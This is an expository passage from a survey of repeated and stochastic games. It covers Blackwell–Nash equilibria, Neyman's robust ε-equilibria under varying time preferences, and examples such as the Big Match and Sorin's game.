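This probability is 0.322 at γ = 0.9 and 0.332 at γ = 0.99. It changes with γ, so no stationary profile is an exact equilibrium at two different discount factors.

But the change is small. Suppose player 1 always chooses Top with probability 1/3, the limit as γ approaches 1. Player 1 then cannot gain by deviating, and player 2 can gain at most 4(1 − γ)/(3(1 + γ)), which is about 0.007 at γ = 0.99. The fixed profile is therefore an exact equilibrium under the average criterion and an ε-equilibrium for every γ close enough to 1.

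In games with one state, a Blackwell–Nash equilibrium always exists, but there may be fewer equilibrium payoffs than in the ordinary folk theorem. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* explains that there may be fewer because robustness restricts how players can randomise. If a player randomises between two actions, both must give the same discounted sum at every γ in some interval. The difference between the two sums is a power series in γ that is 0 throughout this interval, so all its coefficients are 0. The first coefficient is the difference in immediate reward, so both actions must give the same immediate reward.

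This makes some punishments impossible. In one example, player 2 can hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 only by mixing two actions, but one of them always gives player 2 a higher reward than the other. If player 2 mixes only actions with equal rewards, they can hold player 1 to no less than 3/4.

When every player sees all past actions, a folk theorem holds with these higher minmax levels, provided the set of feasible payoff vectors above them has n dimensions for n players. The restriction is more severe when players have less information. If they see only public signals and have no public lottery, in almost all games they must play either non-random actions or a one-shot equilibrium at every stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent private signals, the only possible outcome is permanent mutual defection.

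### How close are two sets of time preferences?

Neyman does not require exact equilibrium and allows for much more general uncertainty about patience. Each player has their own impatient valuation, which is a non-increasing sequence of weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1, such as discount weights or the weights of a T-stage average.

The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between the weights they give to the same stage. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.6 give valuations that are 0.1 apart, but 0.99 and 0.999 give valuations only 0.009 apart. If two valuations both have a first weight of at most δ, all their weights lie between 0 and δ, so the valuations are at most δ apart. Increasingly patient valuations therefore get closer to each other, even if one comes from discounting and the other from a long finite horizon.

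As γ approaches 1, the discount weights approach a list of zeros, which is not itself an impatient valuation. Their distance from that list is 1 − γ.

Two valuations that are close in this sense can still give the same stream very different scores. For example, a stream of 256 zeros followed by 1s forever scores 0.076 at γ = 0.99 and 0.774 at γ = 0.999. If we instead measured distance by summing the differences over all stages, close valuations would give similar scores, because the scores could differ by at most that sum times the largest reward. Under Neyman's distance, scores stay stable only if players choose their strategies carefully.

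### Equilibria that survive small errors

Neyman defines a robust ε-equilibrium for a set of combinations of valuations, where each combination gives every player one valuation. A profile is a robust ε-equilibrium if no player can deviate and get a score, under any combination in the set, that is more than ε above what the profile gives that player under the same or any other combination in the set. The profile is then an ε-equilibrium for every combination in the set, and each player's score from it varies by at most ε across the set.

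A game has robust equilibria if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every set of combinations with diameter below δ has a robust ε-equilibrium. The diameter is the largest distance between two combinations in the set, measured for the player whose valuations differ most. Neyman proves that a game with finitely many states has robust equilibria if and only if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. A single approximate equilibrium can deliver such a payoff for all sufficiently patient players.

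This covers all finite two-player games and several of the previous section's classes of games with more players. For each ε, a finite list of profiles is enough for every combination of valuations, including those where one player is very patient and another is not.

Robustness can also matter when each player is a group. Neyman gives the example of countries negotiating over climate policy, where agencies and generations within a country may discount at different rates. A robust profile does not require averaging their discount factors. Averaging does not always work because, as Neyman notes, citing Jackson and Yariv, no single time-consistent preference can represent such a group while respecting unanimity and avoiding a dictator.

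### How the proof works

The difficulty is that weight can move to ever later stages. For example, a valuation might give half its weight to the first stage and spread the rest evenly over the next T stages. As T grows, every weight after the first tends to 0, so the limiting weights add up to only half the original total.

Neyman assigns the missing weight to the long-run payoff from the state that play has reached. The players follow a profile with two parts:

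1. Up to some cut-off stage, they play an approximate equilibrium of a finite game. A player's score in this game is the weighted sum of the early rewards, plus the missing weight times the uniform equilibrium payoff from the state at the cut-off.
2. After the cut-off, they switch to a profile that approximately delivers that uniform payoff.

If the valuations change by at most δ, the weights before a cut-off at stage t change by at most tδ in total, which is small when δ is small. The later weights may change a lot in total, but no single later stage has much weight. The score from these stages is therefore a mixture of mostly long averages, and the second part of the profile controls all of them.

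Suppose the first stage of the Big Match has half of the weight. If player 1 continues, the remaining half is worth 1/2 per unit of weight, since 1/2 is the uniform value. At the first stage, continuing is therefore worth 3/4 against Left and 1/4 against Right, while stopping is worth 0 against Left and 1 against Right. Player 1 should stop with probability 1/3 and, if play continues, switch to the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. This guarantees nearly 1/2 for every large T.

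The limiting lists form a compact set, meaning that every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. Finitely many neighbourhoods, each with its own profile, are therefore enough to cover all valuations. However, this argument gives no formula for how small δ must be for a given ε.

### The stronger result for zero-sum games

For every finite two-player zero-sum game and every ε > 0, Neyman constructs a rule that assigns an ε-optimal strategy to each valuation, so that a small change in the valuation changes the strategy only slightly. The size of change allowed for a given accuracy is the same at every valuation, however patient the players are. The value therefore also changes gradually with the weights.

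Player 1 can move between two neighbourhoods by choosing one of their two strategies at random and slowly changing the probabilities. If both strategies guarantee a given payoff, so does a random choice between them.

Nash equilibria cannot be blended this way. In the game that Agranov and colleagues used, each of the two coordinated outcomes is an equilibrium. But if each player independently chooses one of the two with equal probability, they fail to coordinate half the time, and either player can gain by always choosing the action that could pay them 6.

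A public signal before play solves this problem because all players can then switch together. Neyman therefore obtains gradually changing ε-equilibria for games with suitable public or private signals. Such equilibria exist in every finite game, with any number of players, if a mediator can send private signals during play.

These results require weights that never increase from one stage to the next. Ziliotto proves that the values in zero-sum games still converge for some weights that go up and down, provided they vary little enough from stage to stage. But the existence of a single near-optimal strategy does not extend to such weights, as Ziliotto shows with a game that has one non-absorbing state.

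### Why past rewards matter

If the players know the valuations exactly, there is an equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state and the stage number. A robust strategy, one that works for all sufficiently patient valuations, may also have to depend on the history. In the Big Match, for example, the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy is robust, but no strategy based only on the stage number is.

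Neyman contrasts this with the sunk-cost principle, under which past rewards should affect choices only through the current state. When several valuations are possible, early rewards may have been good under some and poor under others. Later choices can make up for the poor results, but only if the player remembers what happened.

History is not necessary in one-player problems, irreducible games or zero-sum games with perfect information.

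### Why exact equilibria can still jump

These theorems are consistent with the games of Sorin and of Renault and Ziliotto, in which exact equilibrium payoffs change abruptly or differ between the two criteria. Robustness allows a tolerance ε, which is fixed before determining how close the valuations must be. An exact equilibrium has no such tolerance, and a tiny change in γ can break the indifference on which it depends.

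Neyman shows this with one player, who chooses once between two streams. The first gives 1 now and 0 forever after, and the second gives 0 now and 1 forever after. If the first stage has weight w₁, the streams score w₁ and 1 − w₁, so the optimal choice jumps from the second stream to the first as w₁ rises past 1/2. But at w₁ = 0.51, choosing the second stream lowers the score by only 0.02. A player who tolerates a loss of 0.02 can choose either stream whenever w₁ is between 0.49 and 0.51, and can shift gradually from one to the other by randomising.

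Robustness requires only that some approximate equilibrium survives a small change in the valuations. In the seven-state game, the equilibrium in which player 1 exits immediately survives, even though the rest of the segment keeps appearing and disappearing.

In Sorin's game, the exact equilibrium at γ = 0.99 is not robust. If the true discount factor were 0.999, only 0.009 away in Neyman's distance, player 2 could gain a lot by deviating. The robust profiles for very patient players are the history-dependent ones that support Sorin's segment. They remain ε-equilibria if the players have different discount factors, both close enough to 1, or if one player discounts and the other averages.
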